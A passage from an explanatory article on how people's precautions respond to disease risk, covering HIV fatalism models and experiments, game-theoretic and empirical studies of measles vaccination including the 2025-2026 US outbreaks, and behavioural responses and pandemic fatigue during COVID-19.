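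Dupas assigned the information at random, so hidden differences between the groups are less likely to explain the result. Pregnancy is also harder to misreport than sexual behaviour. But a pregnancy shows only that unprotected sex took place, not that anyone caught HIV. The estimated cost of each infection prevented ranged from just under $400 to almost $2,000. Oster also points out that the total number of partners went up.

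### When a higher risk makes people less careful

In the evidence so far, people who saw more danger were more careful, if only slightly. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, argued that this may not hold for people with many partners. As HIV becomes more common, it can be rational for them to become fatalistic and reduce their risk-taking only slightly, or even take more risks.

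Suppose an infection has a severity of 100, and giving up one sexual encounter is a loss of 6. Each encounter carries the same chance of infection, *x*. Someone with no earlier encounters has an expected loss of 100*x* from the first. If someone has already had four encounters and doesn't know whether they were infected, a fifth can infect them only if the first four didn't. The probability of that is (1 − *x*)⁴, so the expected loss from the fifth is lower, at 100*x*(1 − *x*)⁴.

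| Chance of infection per encounter | Expected loss with no earlier exposures | Expected loss after four exposures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 20 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.01 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, neither person thinks the precaution worthwhile. At 20 per cent, both do. At 50 per cent, the person with no earlier exposures is even more careful, but the person with earlier exposures no longer takes the precaution. That person takes it only when the risk is between about 9 and 36 per cent.

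People become fatalistic in this way because infection seems too likely, which depends on how common the virus is and how easily it spreads. Greater severity does not have this effect. If the infection were twice as severe, every figure in the table would double, and the experienced person would still be careful at 50 per cent, with an expected loss of 6.2.

Kremer also argued that when cautious people have fewer partners, the partners still available are more likely to be infected. In a group of 100, 90 people might have one partner a year, with 5 per cent of them infected, and the other 10 might have nine partners a year, with 40 per cent infected. The two groups account for equal numbers of encounters, so a randomly met partner has a 22.5 per cent chance of being infected. If the cautious group halves its activity and the other does not, that chance rises to about 28 per cent, although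 nobody new has caught the virus. The higher risk may lead more of the cautious people to withdraw and make more of the others fatalistic. The same society could therefore settle at either a low or a high level of infection, and Kremer suggests that early public health measures might steer it towards the low one. Preliminary calculations in Kremer's earlier paper, *Can Having Fewer Partners Increase Prevalence of Aids?*, suggested that most people had so few partners that cutting back further would make HIV more common in the long run.

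*Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) tested for fatalism in southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. The chance of catching it from one unprotected sex act with an infected partner is about one in a thousand, but people in the group that received no information put it at 74 per cent on average. A school textbook in use at the time described a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

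In 2012, interviewers visited 70 villages in one district. In half of them, chosen at random, they told adults that a person who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 per cent chance of infection in a year. This good news should make most people less careful, but it should make fatalists more careful, because they learn that being careful could still protect them.

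Kerwin found both responses among the 1,292 people whom interviewers reached again one to four months later. On average, the information increased sexual activity by 11 per cent. In the tenth of the sample with the highest initial estimates of the risk (112 people), it reduced sexual activity by 49 per cent, or about 0.8 acts a week. It also raised the share of this group who said they had since taken an HIV test by about 25 percentage points. A 2014 version of Kerwin's paper puts the fatalistic share of the population at "over 10%". That figure describes where the average response changes direction. The experiment can't show how many of the 112 people were individually fatalistic.

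The experiment chose villages at random but did not randomize people's initial beliefs. People with the highest estimates of the risk were older and had been sexually active for longer. Kerwin accounted for the differences that the survey recorded, but there may have been others. Sexual activity was also self-reported. Kerwin's 2018 version adds that the experiment only ever lowered people's estimates of the risk, so it showed fatalism going away but not setting in. Using false information to frighten people into fatalism would be unethical.

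The details fit the theory only loosely. Kerwin's formula implies that fatalism should begin at a risk of 63 per cent for someone with one unavoidable exposure and 22 per cent for someone with four. In the data, it began abruptly at a risk above 80 per cent. Kerwin suggests that people may use a cruder rule, believing they are safe up to some number of exposures and certainly infected after it. The drop in sexual activity was larger among people who had been more active at the start, as the theory predicts. But it was not clearly larger among those who thought they might already have HIV, so Kerwin infers that most of the fatalism concerned future exposures people expected, such as a condom breaking.

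Studies of HIV testing offer more evidence about this reasoning, because they show how people behave once they know whether they are infected. In urban Kenya, a study by Gong found that people who unexpectedly tested negative took far fewer risks afterwards, and people who unexpectedly tested positive took more. Self-interest would predict this, since infected people who use condoms protect only others. But Philipson reports that in San Francisco in the late 1980s, high-risk people who learned that they were uninfected had 16 per cent more sexual contact. The results may differ because fewer of the San Franciscans had expected to test positive, or because they found it easier to meet partners once they could say they were negative.

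Kerwin suggests that Americans responded strongly to HIV and Africans weakly partly because a fatalistic minority would offset some of everyone else's caution. Both this and Oster's account may be true. In a rough calculation in an earlier version of Oster's paper, adjusting for differences in income and life expectancy brought the African response close to that of gay men in the United States. If that calculation is right, fatalism explains little of the overall difference, though it may still matter for particular groups. CUNY SPH's *Fatalism hinders HIV self-testing uptake among Kenyan truck drivers* (2024) reports that offering self-testing kits raised testing at first, but the effect was gone within six months. The researchers suspect that fatalistic attitudes were the reason.

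### What treatment did to caution

The drugs of the mid-1990s turned HIV from a nearly always fatal infection into one that people could live with for decades. On the simple model, this drop in severity should have made uninfected people less careful. In 1999, Philipson predicted that the new drugs would reduce safe sex and that the resulting infections would offset some of the drugs' benefit.

*HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior* (Goldman, Lakdawalla and Sood, 2004; journal version 2006) starts from the fact that infections rose as treatment improved. It studies adults who already had HIV and finds that treatment led them to take more sexual risks. Comparing treated and untreated patients directly would mislead, because sicker patients are more likely to seek treatment and less likely to have much sex. The paper therefore uses access to health insurance, which affects who gets the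 drugs, to isolate the effect of treatment. This works only if insurance has no other connection with sexual behaviour, which is debatable, since insured and uninsured people differ in many ways.

The result does not prove Philipson's prediction. Treated patients were healthier and so more able to have sex, and they may not have become any less afraid of HIV, which they already had. Their behavior mainly put their partners at risk. Uninfected people might even have had more reason for caution, because more infected people were well enough to look for partners.

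Treatment also gives people more reason to protect their health, because they can expect to live longer. Kerwin cites work by Baranov and Kohler showing that people saved more and invested more in education when HIV became less deadly. If Oster is right about life expectancy, people with better prospects should also take more care to avoid other fatal risks. For HIV itself, a longer life expectancy should encourage caution while the lower risk of death from infection should reduce it, and none of these studies measures the net effect among uninfected people.

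Male circumcision is a cleaner case of a falling risk because it more than halves a man's risk of catching HIV from an infected woman but does nothing for a man who is already infected. One study that Kerwin describes found that circumcision led to less unprotected sex, possibly because the men no longer felt doomed. If people simply traded safety for pleasure, it should have led to more. Another study found that telling men about the protection made uncircumcised men more careful but did not change circumcised men's behaviour.

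Drugs later made it harder to tell what counts as taking a risk. Antiretroviral treatment can reduce the chance that an infected person transmits HIV by up to 96 per cent, so a couple who start treatment and stop using condoms may be in less danger than when they used condoms without treatment. Similarly, a person who stops using condoms but reliably takes pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that uninfected people take to avoid infection, is still taking a precaution. Owino, Johnson-Peretz and colleagues held discussions with 93 people aged 15 to 24 in rural Kenya and Uganda in 2017 and 2018, as PrEP was becoming widely available. They found that these young people's view of the risk was influenced by how many people around them were on HIV treatment and by what they heard from friends. They did not measure whether anyone took more risks as a result.

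## Measles: how vaccination responds when the disease is rare

Measles lacks most of the features that made HIV hard to avoid. A child who catches measles is visibly ill within a couple of weeks, and two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are 97 per cent effective at preventing it. Most children recover, but before there was a vaccine, measles killed about 500 Americans a year, according to a doctor interviewed by Contagion Live (2026). It also caused about 1,000 cases a year of encephalitis, a brain inflammation that left a quarter of the affected children permanently blind or deaf.

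The vaccine prevented most of this harm, so parents no longer had the experience that had made them want it. Parents in the 1950s knew children who had had measles, while parents today have probably never seen a case, though many have seen a baby run a fever after an injection. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* models how parents' incentive to vaccinate changes over time. When a vaccine is new, the disease is common and parents have good reason to vaccinate every child. Each later group of children is safer because earlier groups were vaccinated, and eventually some parents can do better by relying on other people's vaccinations.

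The same problem applies to more severe diseases. The expected loss in the precaution rule is severity multiplied by the chance of infection, so severity hardly matters once that chance is close to zero. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* points out that this should hold even for smallpox, which killed many of the people it infected.

### The vaccination game

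Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, analysed the parent's decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Let *r* be the harm that parents expect from the vaccine divided by the harm they expect from a case of measles. Let *p* be the share of children who are vaccinated, and π the chance that an unvaccinated child will ever catch measles at that coverage. Parents who think only of their own child vaccinate when

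π > *r*.

As coverage rises, π falls. If π is above *r*, more parents vaccinate, and if it is below *r*, fewer do, so coverage settles where the two are equal.

To find π, we need the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is how many people one case would infect if nobody were immune. While measles circulates at a steady level, each case infects exactly one other person, so a fraction 1/*R*₀ of the population must still be able to catch it. In the simplest version of the model, where the risks of infection and death are the same at every age, this is also the fraction of each generation that goes through life with neither the vaccine nor the disease. The unvaccinated make up 1 − *p* of a generation. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the share of unvaccinated people who escape infection, so

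π = 1 − 1/[*R*₀(1 − *p*)].

If we set this equal to *r*, we find that voluntary coverage is

*p* = 1 − 1/[*R*₀(1 − *r*)].

The disease dies out only if vaccination coverage reaches 1 − 1/*R*₀. Voluntary coverage is below this level whenever parents think the vaccine carries any risk.

For example, suppose that *R*₀ is 15, a plausible figure for measles, and that parents think the vaccine is a tenth as harmful as the disease. Elimination requires coverage of 93.3 per cent, but voluntary coverage settles at 92.6 per cent. Each person in the unvaccinated 7.4 per cent has a one-in-ten chance of catching measles, so 0.74 per cent of each generation catches it. In a country with 3.6 million births a year, that is about 27,000 cases a year, indefinitely.

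If measles were twice as severe, *r* would be half as large and there would be slightly under half as many cases. The total harm from infection would barely change, much as in the model of weekly precautions.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous parents believe the vaccine is. Serious reactions to it are extremely rare. If parents put *r* at one in a thousand, coverage would fall short of the level needed for elimination by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and there would be only about 240 cases a year. Well-informed, self-interested parents would therefore come very close to eliminating measles if they considered the risk over their child's whole life. Coverage would fall far short only if parents greatly overestimated the danger of the vaccine or considered only the near future.

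Bauch and Earn also concluded that vaccine scares tend to reduce coverage more for more infectious diseases, and that coverage is hard to restore afterwards even if people become much less afraid of the vaccine. The formula gives the first result if the scare stops vaccination altogether. Coverage then falls from 92.6 per cent to zero for measles, but only from 78 per cent to zero for a disease with an *R*₀ of 5. A milder scare reduces coverage less for measles than for the less infectious disease. If *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 6 percentage points for measles and 18 for the other disease.

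*Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review of such models, describes one in which parents respond to recent cases. Three-quarters of parents always vaccinate, and the rest are more likely to vaccinate the more cases they remember. Their memory lasts four months on average. For an infection like measles, this produces an epidemic about every 12 years. Coverage reaches 96 per cent when parents are most alarmed, above the 93 per cent needed for elimination, but it averages less than 80 per cent because the alarm doesn't last. In models of this kind, the disease disappears only if enough parents vaccinate when there are no cases.

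### What parents did during outbreaks

The United States had a resurgence of measles from 1989 to 1991. *Private Vaccination and Public Health* (Philipson, 1996) used the National Health Interview Survey for 1984 to 1990 to compare the age in months at which children were first vaccinated against measles with the prevalence of measles in their state. It found strong evidence that children were vaccinated younger where measles was more common.

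A child who has the first dose at 13 months instead of 18 is safer for those five months but may well have been vaccinated eventually anyway, so earlier vaccination doesn't necessarily mean that more children are vaccinated. The survey data also stop partway through the resurgence. Philipson argues that the more parents respond to prevalence, the less they respond to price. One reason is that a subsidy that increases vaccination also makes the disease rarer, which reduces demand for the vaccine.

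A measles outbreak in California between 1988 and 1990 caused more than 16,000 cases and 75 deaths. *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States* (2020) cites research showing that vaccination rose most where the media covered the outbreak most, and that the response weakened with time and distance.

The most detailed study, Oster's *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (2016), is mainly about whooping cough, because measles had become too rare to provide much data. It combined vaccination records for children starting kindergarten with disease counts in each county. The longest series, from California, ran from 1991 to 2011. Oster compared each county with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties.

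In the year after a large outbreak, averaging about 150 cases, the share of new kindergartners vaccinated against whooping cough rose by 1.2 percentage points. Because few children were unvaccinated to begin with, this reduced their number by 28 per cent. An outbreak of about five cases raised coverage by roughly 0.4 points, or 20 children in an average county. Thirty times as many cases therefore produced only three times the response. In the terms of the simple model, the prevalence elasticity was low once people knew of any cases.

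The effect was strongest for outbreaks in the year before children started school and much weaker for earlier ones. Internet searches for the disease and its vaccine rose during an outbreak but returned to normal within a month or two. Only 5 per cent of the yearly county records had any measles cases, compared with about half for whooping cough. Vaccination rose after measles outbreaks of 15 or more cases, but this estimate depends on very few outbreaks.

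More whooping cough in a county one year generally did not mean more the next, and if anything there was slightly less, so parents were not simply responding to a greater danger. Oster suggests that some parents treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case. The published version, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), concludes that a model of parents who are both short-sighted and irrational fits the evidence best. Such parents would leave their children unvaccinated in years with little disease, even if vaccination were the better choice over the child's whole life.

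Vaccination also rose more in states that managed outbreaks centrally and in counties that routinely told the media about them. This suggests that the way officials publicized outbreaks mattered, but they did not choose these arrangements at random, so the states and counties may have differed in other ways.

A second study, *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization*, looked at babies born during or just after whooping cough outbreaks in their state. They were more likely than other babies to have their first whooping cough vaccination on time, at two months. The increase was concentrated among poorer and less educated families. These babies were also more likely to have other vaccines, whereas Oster found no such effect among kindergartners. The difference may be because babies often have several vaccines at one visit, while a five-year-old who is catching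 up may need only one.

### The American outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread there continuously. In 2025 the country had 2,289 confirmed cases, many of them from an outbreak that began in west Texas. Three people died, the first American measles deaths in more than a decade. Good Morning America (2026) reports that those who died were two unvaccinated children in Texas and an unvaccinated adult in New Mexico.

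The following year was much worse. Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed 6,943 cases by 3 December 2026. This was the highest annual total since 1991. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) adds that 775 patients were hospitalized. In Pennsylvania, the total rose from 12 cases in March to 693 by 11 September (RT Magazine, 2026). On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status because one strain had circulated for at least 12 months.

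The CDC counted 12 measles deaths in 2026, but state health departments counted at least 15, nine of them in Pennsylvania. In December, officials were still working on a standard definition of a measles death. On either count, measles killed roughly one in every 500 people with a confirmed case.

Vaccination rose sharply in at least one affected state, New Mexico, which had 99 cases between February and August 2025. The Albuquerque Journal reports that about 15,700 people there received an MMR vaccine between 1 February and 3 April, nearly double the 8,472 in the same period of 2024. The CDC's report on the outbreak, *Measles Outbreak*, gives an increase of 55 per cent for January to September. The smaller increase over the longer period may mean that the response weakened, although that period also includes January, before New Mexico had any cases.

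Children accounted for a minority of the extra doses. Over all of 2025, doses given to people under 18 rose by only 18 per cent, from 27,988 to 32,890. Some of the additional doses may have been ones that children would otherwise have had later. New Mexico also ran a large publicity campaign and made the vaccine easier to get, so the increase doesn't show how many more people would have been vaccinated out of fear of measles alone.

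Texas's vaccination registry showed a significant increase in vaccinations in the first three months of 2025, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Vaccine Uptake Improves Amid Measles Momentum*. Most Texans are not in the registry, so nobody knows the true size of the increase.

Nationally, 95.2 per cent of kindergartners had the required MMR doses in the 2019–20 school year. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* reports that this had fallen to 92.4 per cent by 2025–26, and that coverage fell from the previous year for every vaccine it tracks. The 2025–26 kindergartners started school just after the Texas outbreak, and Oster found the strongest response among kindergartners who started school just after an outbreak. Georgetown CCF's *new cdc data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) reports that only 11 states were still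 above 95 per cent, the usual target for preventing outbreaks.

Vaccination may still respond to the larger epidemic of 2026. More than half of that year's cases came after 4 September, when most children had already started the 2026–27 school year, so any effect on new kindergartners would mostly appear in the 2027–28 figures.

### Other explanations for the decline

Measles is rare, which probably explains part of the weak national response. Even in 2026 there was only about one confirmed case for every 50,000 Americans. If one in 20 Americans had no protection and nearly all the cases were among them, each had about a one-in-2,500 chance of infection that year. A parent who looks only a year ahead could easily ignore a risk that small.

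But the timing of the decline is a problem for this explanation. Measles was rare throughout the 2000s and 2010s, yet coverage was still above 95 per cent in 2019–20. It then fell as measles became more common. Something else must have changed. Obvious candidates are COVID-19, the disputes over its vaccines, and pandemic fatigue (a general weariness with health precautions).

The figures on exemptions point to distrust and politics. American schools require vaccinations, but most states let parents refuse them for religious or personal reasons. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that the share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent in one year, while the Trump administration was making controversial changes to vaccine policy. Georgetown CCF found that medical exemptions had not increased since 2019–20,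 so the whole increase came from parents' objections. In August 2026, the national association of school nurses, quoted by K-12 Dive, warned that conflicting recommendations confuse families and undermine confidence in vaccines.

The pattern of cases also suggests that unvaccinated people live near one another. *Statistical physics of vaccination* gives a formula for the share of cases that should occur in vaccinated people if everyone mixes at random. With kindergarten coverage of 92.4 per cent and a 97 per cent effective vaccine, that share is about 27 per cent. In 2026 only about 3 per cent of cases were in people known to be vaccinated. Kindergarten coverage is a rough guide to coverage in the whole population, and some people of unknown status had probably been vaccinated, but the gap is very large. Unvaccinated people in these communities faced a much greater danger than you would expect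 from the national figures, and many still did not get vaccinated.

Distrust and low prevalence can also reinforce each other. In the vaccination game, parents compare the risk of the vaccine with the risk of infection, so a mild doubt that would matter little when measles is common can lead them to refuse the vaccine when it is rare. Parents who think the chance of measles is zero have no reason to accept even a vaccine they consider safe, which may be why reassurance alone has done so little. Oster describes a randomized trial in which correcting the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism made fewer parents believe it, but did not make them more willing to vaccinate.

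A less political explanation is that some families have trouble getting the vaccine. In 2025–26, 7.6 per cent of kindergartners lacked proof of full MMR vaccination, but at most 4.2 per cent had an exemption, so at least 3.4 per cent had neither. Some of these children had probably missed appointments or had no regular doctor, and others may have been vaccinated without their school having the records. New Mexico both publicised the vaccine and made it easier to get, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. But the size of the increase suggests that many people were willing to have the vaccine once they were prompted and it was convenient.

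### Whether school mandates did better

By 1980 every American state required vaccinations for children starting school. Before that, surveys suggested that parents had their children vaccinated mainly during epidemics, when it was often too late. With the mandates in place, coverage stayed high through years with almost no measles. *Statistical physics of vaccination* reports the same pattern for polio and diphtheria in Western countries, where coverage stayed for decades above the level needed for elimination while vaccination was essentially compulsory. The review expresses doubt that a fully voluntary system could achieve this.

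This is good evidence that mandates helped, though it does not isolate their effect. Doctors recommended the vaccine throughout the period, and parents may have followed their advice out of habit or to protect other people's children. Mandates also did not prevent the resurgence of 1989–91. They applied at about age five, so the vaccination of younger children still depended on their parents.

Oster's results suggest that mandates and private caution partly work together. Parents of kindergartners responded most strongly to whooping cough outbreaks shortly before their children started school, when they had to either vaccinate or apply for an exemption. An outbreak may have changed some parents' decisions because the school's deadline forced them to make one. Oster also notes that tightening school rules appears to raise vaccination more than educating parents does, although it may concentrate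 unvaccinated children in a few schools and make outbreaks there more likely.

Mandates have a further advantage if governments pass them during an outbreak and keep them afterwards. Popular Science's *Can pro-vaccine bills save us from ourselves?* describes a study that found legislators proposed more pro-vaccine bills after outbreaks, but did not propose more anti-vaccine bills when disease was rare. A proposed bill may not become law, and rising exemptions show that a mandate can weaken while it remains in force. But the remaining rules covered most children. If every kindergartner without an exemption had been fully vaccinated in 2025–26, national MMR coverage would have been at least 95.8 per cent.

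## COVID-19: caution that rose and fell with deaths

In the spring of 2020 there was no COVID-19 vaccine, so people protected themselves mainly by staying away from one another, which was expensive and lonely. They had a rough idea of the danger because news outlets reported deaths every day, whereas HIV had spread unseen for years. Those reports, together with mobile phone data on how much people went out, give an unusually detailed record of how people adjust a burdensome precaution as a danger grows and shrinks.

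### Fear and legal orders

Many governments ordered people to stay at home, so empty shops could reflect obedience as well as caution. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the two using phone data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses from March to mid-May 2020. They compared businesses in the same area but under different rules, such as those in the Quad Cities, where the Illinois towns had a stay-at-home order and the neighbouring Iowa towns never did.

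Customer visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. A simpler analysis made the orders' effect look about ten times as large, because governments imposed them just as people were becoming frightened. Visits had begun to fall before most of the orders took effect. Within each industry, busy shops lost more customers than quiet ones, which is consistent with people avoiding infection. Activity fell by 8 per cent when governments imposed the orders and rose by 5 per cent when they lifted them, so lifting the orders did little to bring customers back.

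People also responded to deaths nearby. Even among counties in the same local area, visits fell further in those with more COVID-19 deaths. Taken at face value, this relationship would account for about half of the total fall in visits.

Comparing places on either side of a border misses effects that cross it. An order in Illinois may have alarmed people in Iowa, and announcements from Washington reached both. The 7 points therefore measure only what a local order added, not the effect of everything governments did. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* lists other American studies with similar findings, including one that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not. The international evidence is more mixed. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied economic growth in 42 countries over the first three quarters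 of 2020. The death rate was important in some of their analyses, but when they followed the same countries over time, lockdown strictness mattered more.

Distant deaths seem to have had much less effect. New York City reacted late and suffered a terrible first wave. Italy had been through the same thing a few weeks earlier, which was a clear warning because air travel made it likely that the virus would spread. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, note that New York's deaths then appeared to change behaviour in the rest of the United States far more than Europe's had.

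### Why deaths levelled off and then came back

*Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics* (Atkeson, 2021) reports that epidemic models in which people never change their behaviour predicted a short catastrophe, with 10 to 20 per cent of Americans ill at once and 30,000 to 60,000 deaths a day at the peak. Daily deaths stayed below 10,000, but the epidemic lasted much longer than the models predicted. Atkeson compares people's behaviour to a car's cruise control. People and governments take precautions when deaths rise, which slows the spread of the virus, then relax when deaths fall, which lets it spread faster again.

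Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, worked out where such a system settles. In one version of their model, *D* is the current number of deaths a day and *H* is the number at which people's caution halves transmission. While almost everyone can still catch the virus, each case infects

*R*₀/[1 + (*D*/*H*)²]

other people, where *R*₀ is the basic reproduction number, as before. Deaths hold steady when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens when

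*D* = *H*√(*R*₀ − 1).

The main example has a population of 10 million, an *R*₀ of 3, an *H* of 50 and a virus that kills 1 per cent of the people it infects. Deaths level off at about 71 a day, from about 7,100 new infections a day. This plateau can last a long time because most people have not yet had the virus and only their caution is holding it back.

Waves appear when deaths lag behind infections. In this model, unchecked infections double about every three and a half days, so they grow nearly sixtyfold in three weeks. If infected people take three weeks to die, people watching the death count are reacting to infections from three weeks earlier, when the epidemic was a small fraction of its present size. By the time they become alarmed, many more deaths are already certain. People then stay at home and infections drop, but deaths keep rising for a while, so people remain careful for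 longer than the current risk requires. When deaths eventually fall, people go out again and infections start to climb, but the death count doesn't reflect the increase for several weeks. Weitz and colleagues varied the time that dying patients spent in hospital from 7 to 28 days, and longer delays produced larger waves.

The waves depend on people having short memories. When Weitz and colleagues modeled people as responding to the total number of deaths so far as well as the current number, the epidemic declined quickly after its peak, because the total never falls and so people stayed cautious.

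Real behaviour in 2020 did not quite fit either version. Weitz and colleagues examined 17 American states and found that in most of them, people began to go out more before deaths had peaked. They suggest that people were tiring of restrictions while making each outing safer, for example by wearing masks. A simpler possibility is that people were watching case counts, which peak before deaths do and so would have given them good reason to relax earlier.

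If caution always fades as deaths fall, it delays infections without preventing many of them. In Atkeson's 2021 model, an epidemic with no change in behaviour killed 1.5 million Americans and was over within a year. With realistic behaviour and no vaccine, it lasted two and a half years and killed 1.27 million. Atkeson then added public measures that halved transmission for two years. The measures saved many lives in the first year, but people took fewer precautions of their own as deaths fell, and the virus returned when the measures ended. The final toll was again 1.27 million. Dasaratha's *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (2020) finds that such risk compensation is most likely to undermine a public health measure near the peak of an epidemic.

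The delay was valuable because vaccines arrived during it. Atkeson and Kissler estimate that caution and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 American lives by February 2024. About 68 per cent of Americans were vaccinated before they first caught the virus, which made that first infection much less dangerous. Neither caution nor vaccines would have achieved much without the other. In their model the actual course of events led to 1.18 million deaths, and the same caution without vaccines led to 1.98 million. With vaccines but no caution, there were 3.35 million, because most people would have caught the virus in 2020, before they could be vaccinated. (Atkeson and Kissler consider this last case unrealistic, since people would surely have reacted to 60,000 deaths a day.)

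This success surprised experts. A well-known 2006 study of pandemic flu had concluded that vaccines would have almost no effect if vaccination began more than 120 days after the world's first case, but people stayed cautious for much longer than that.

### Whether people grew tired of being careful

*Pandemic fatigue* usually means a gradual loss of the will to keep taking precautions, so that the same number of deaths would produce less caution over time. Atkeson (2021), in *A Parsimonious Behavioral SEIR Model of the 2020 COVID Epidemic*, attributes most of the surge in American and British deaths at the end of 2020 to fatigue rather than to the more contagious variant that appeared at the time. But fatigue in this model is a one-time drop in how strongly people respond to deaths, which Atkeson included to fit the data. Such a drop would explain the surge, but the model can't show whether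 weariness caused the drop.

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) measured behaviour more directly, using 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone data from 124. The data covered March to December 2020, and the analysis adjusted for changes in government rules. The table shows how far behaviour had moved from its level in the first month of restrictions, on a five-point scale.

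| Precaution | After 5 to 6 months | After 7 to 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Overall, self-reported distancing fell by 15 per cent before partly recovering. The decline was larger in the phone data. People spent much more time at home in the first month than before the pandemic, but five months later, after accounting for looser rules, 44 per cent of that increase had gone. When Petherick and colleagues also allowed for the weather, whether deaths were rising and internet searches about COVID-19, the declines shrank by only about a fifth.

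In *Flagging vs. rising adherence*, Petherick argues that the contrast with mask-wearing is evidence of fatigue. If people had been responding mainly to the risk of infection, they would have worn masks less as they went out more. Wearing a mask becomes a habit, like wearing a seat belt, while staying at home gets harder the longer it lasts. This argument is reasonable, but masks were scarce at first and became easier to buy, and some people may have worn them so that they could go out, replacing a burdensome precaution with an easier one.

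Distancing declined more steeply in richer countries, so poverty doesn't explain the decline well. If it did, people in poor countries should have had to give up distancing sooner. Trust may explain some of the decline. Distancing held up better in countries where people tend to trust strangers, perhaps because there is little point in staying at home if you expect everyone else to go out.

British psychologists were the sharpest critics of the idea of pandemic fatigue, partly because politicians had used it as a reason to delay restrictions. Michie and West, in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, wrote in October 2020 that the United Kingdom had not yet seen a decline in compliance that could be called fatigue. Reicher and Drury, in *Pandemic fatigue* (2021), reported that about 90 per cent or more of people were still following rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of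 the time. They argued that people believe otherwise because the news covers house parties but not evenings spent watching television.

The exception was self-isolation. Only about 18 per cent of people who were infected, or had been in contact with someone who was, stayed at home as required. Reicher and Drury attribute this to a lack of money and space. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest, though they were just as willing. New York City offered money, hotel rooms and pet care to people in isolation, and compliance there reportedly reached 95 per cent.

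These findings are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. Someone who sees friends twice a month instead of once may truthfully say that they follow the rules most of the time, while their phone records twice as many visits. Later evidence falls between the two positions. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* (Gootjes, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) followed 20,475 Dutch people from December 2020 to March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the epidemic, while behaviour was mostly stable. Distancing was the least followed of the behaviours tracked and declined further, but testing increased. The participants were older and better educated than the Dutch population, so they may also have been more patient with the measures.

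People do seem to have felt fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* (2023) reports surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who felt more weary said they took fewer precautions. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel more weary and demotivated left them less inclined to follow health advice. The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many infections fatigue caused.

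Fatigue makes precautions more burdensome. Under the precaution rule, if another week at home feels 50 per cent more burdensome than the first, people will tolerate 50 per cent more infection before they stay in. Fatigue therefore raises the level of infection at which an epidemic settles, even if nobody abandons precautions altogether.

### Whether a deadlier virus would have met a better response

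COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent of the Americans it infected in 2020. Some people think a deadlier virus would have frightened everyone into stopping it. The formula for the plateau gives this idea some support because, as in the simple model of precautions, doubling the severity halves the number of infections. The same number of people still die each day.

The table below applies the model to three viruses that differ only in the share of infected people they kill. It starts when the plateau begins and assumes that infection gives lasting immunity, so more people become immune as the epidemic continues. The last two columns show what happens if no vaccine arrives and the epidemic continues until two-thirds of the population have been infected, which is enough to end it when *R*₀ is 3.

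| Share of infections that kill | Infections in first year | Deaths in first year | Years until two-thirds infected | Deaths by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 4.2 million | 21,000 | 2.6 | 33,000 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 23,000 | 5.2 | 67,000 |
| 2% | 1.2 million | 25,000 | 10.3 | 133,000 |

If a vaccine arrives after a year, the deadliest of these viruses has infected fewer than a third as many people as the mildest, but killed about a fifth more. It has probably done less hidden harm, such as lasting illness among survivors, if that harm is similar for each infection. Without a vaccine, the deadliest virus eventually kills four times as many people as the mildest. For a deadlier virus to cause fewer deaths, people would have to become less tolerant of deaths as well as more afraid of infection.

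In the model, people respond to deaths in exact proportion to the danger, but real people seem to respond less. COVID-19 was many times more dangerous to a 70-year-old than to a 25-year-old, yet in Petherick and colleagues' surveys, people over 60 scored only 0.33 points higher on the five-point distancing scale in the first month than people of 30 or under. People with chronic illnesses began only 0.16 points ahead of others, though the gap widened over the following months. Both groups may also have had less reason to go out anyway, in which case their response to the greater danger was even smaller.

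SARS, a related disease that appeared in late 2002, is the usual example of a deadlier disease that the world stopped. It killed nearly 10 per cent of the people known to have caught it, almost 800 of about 8,100, and health authorities had contained it by July 2003. Its severity probably helped, because most patients were ill enough to go to hospital, where doctors could identify and isolate them.

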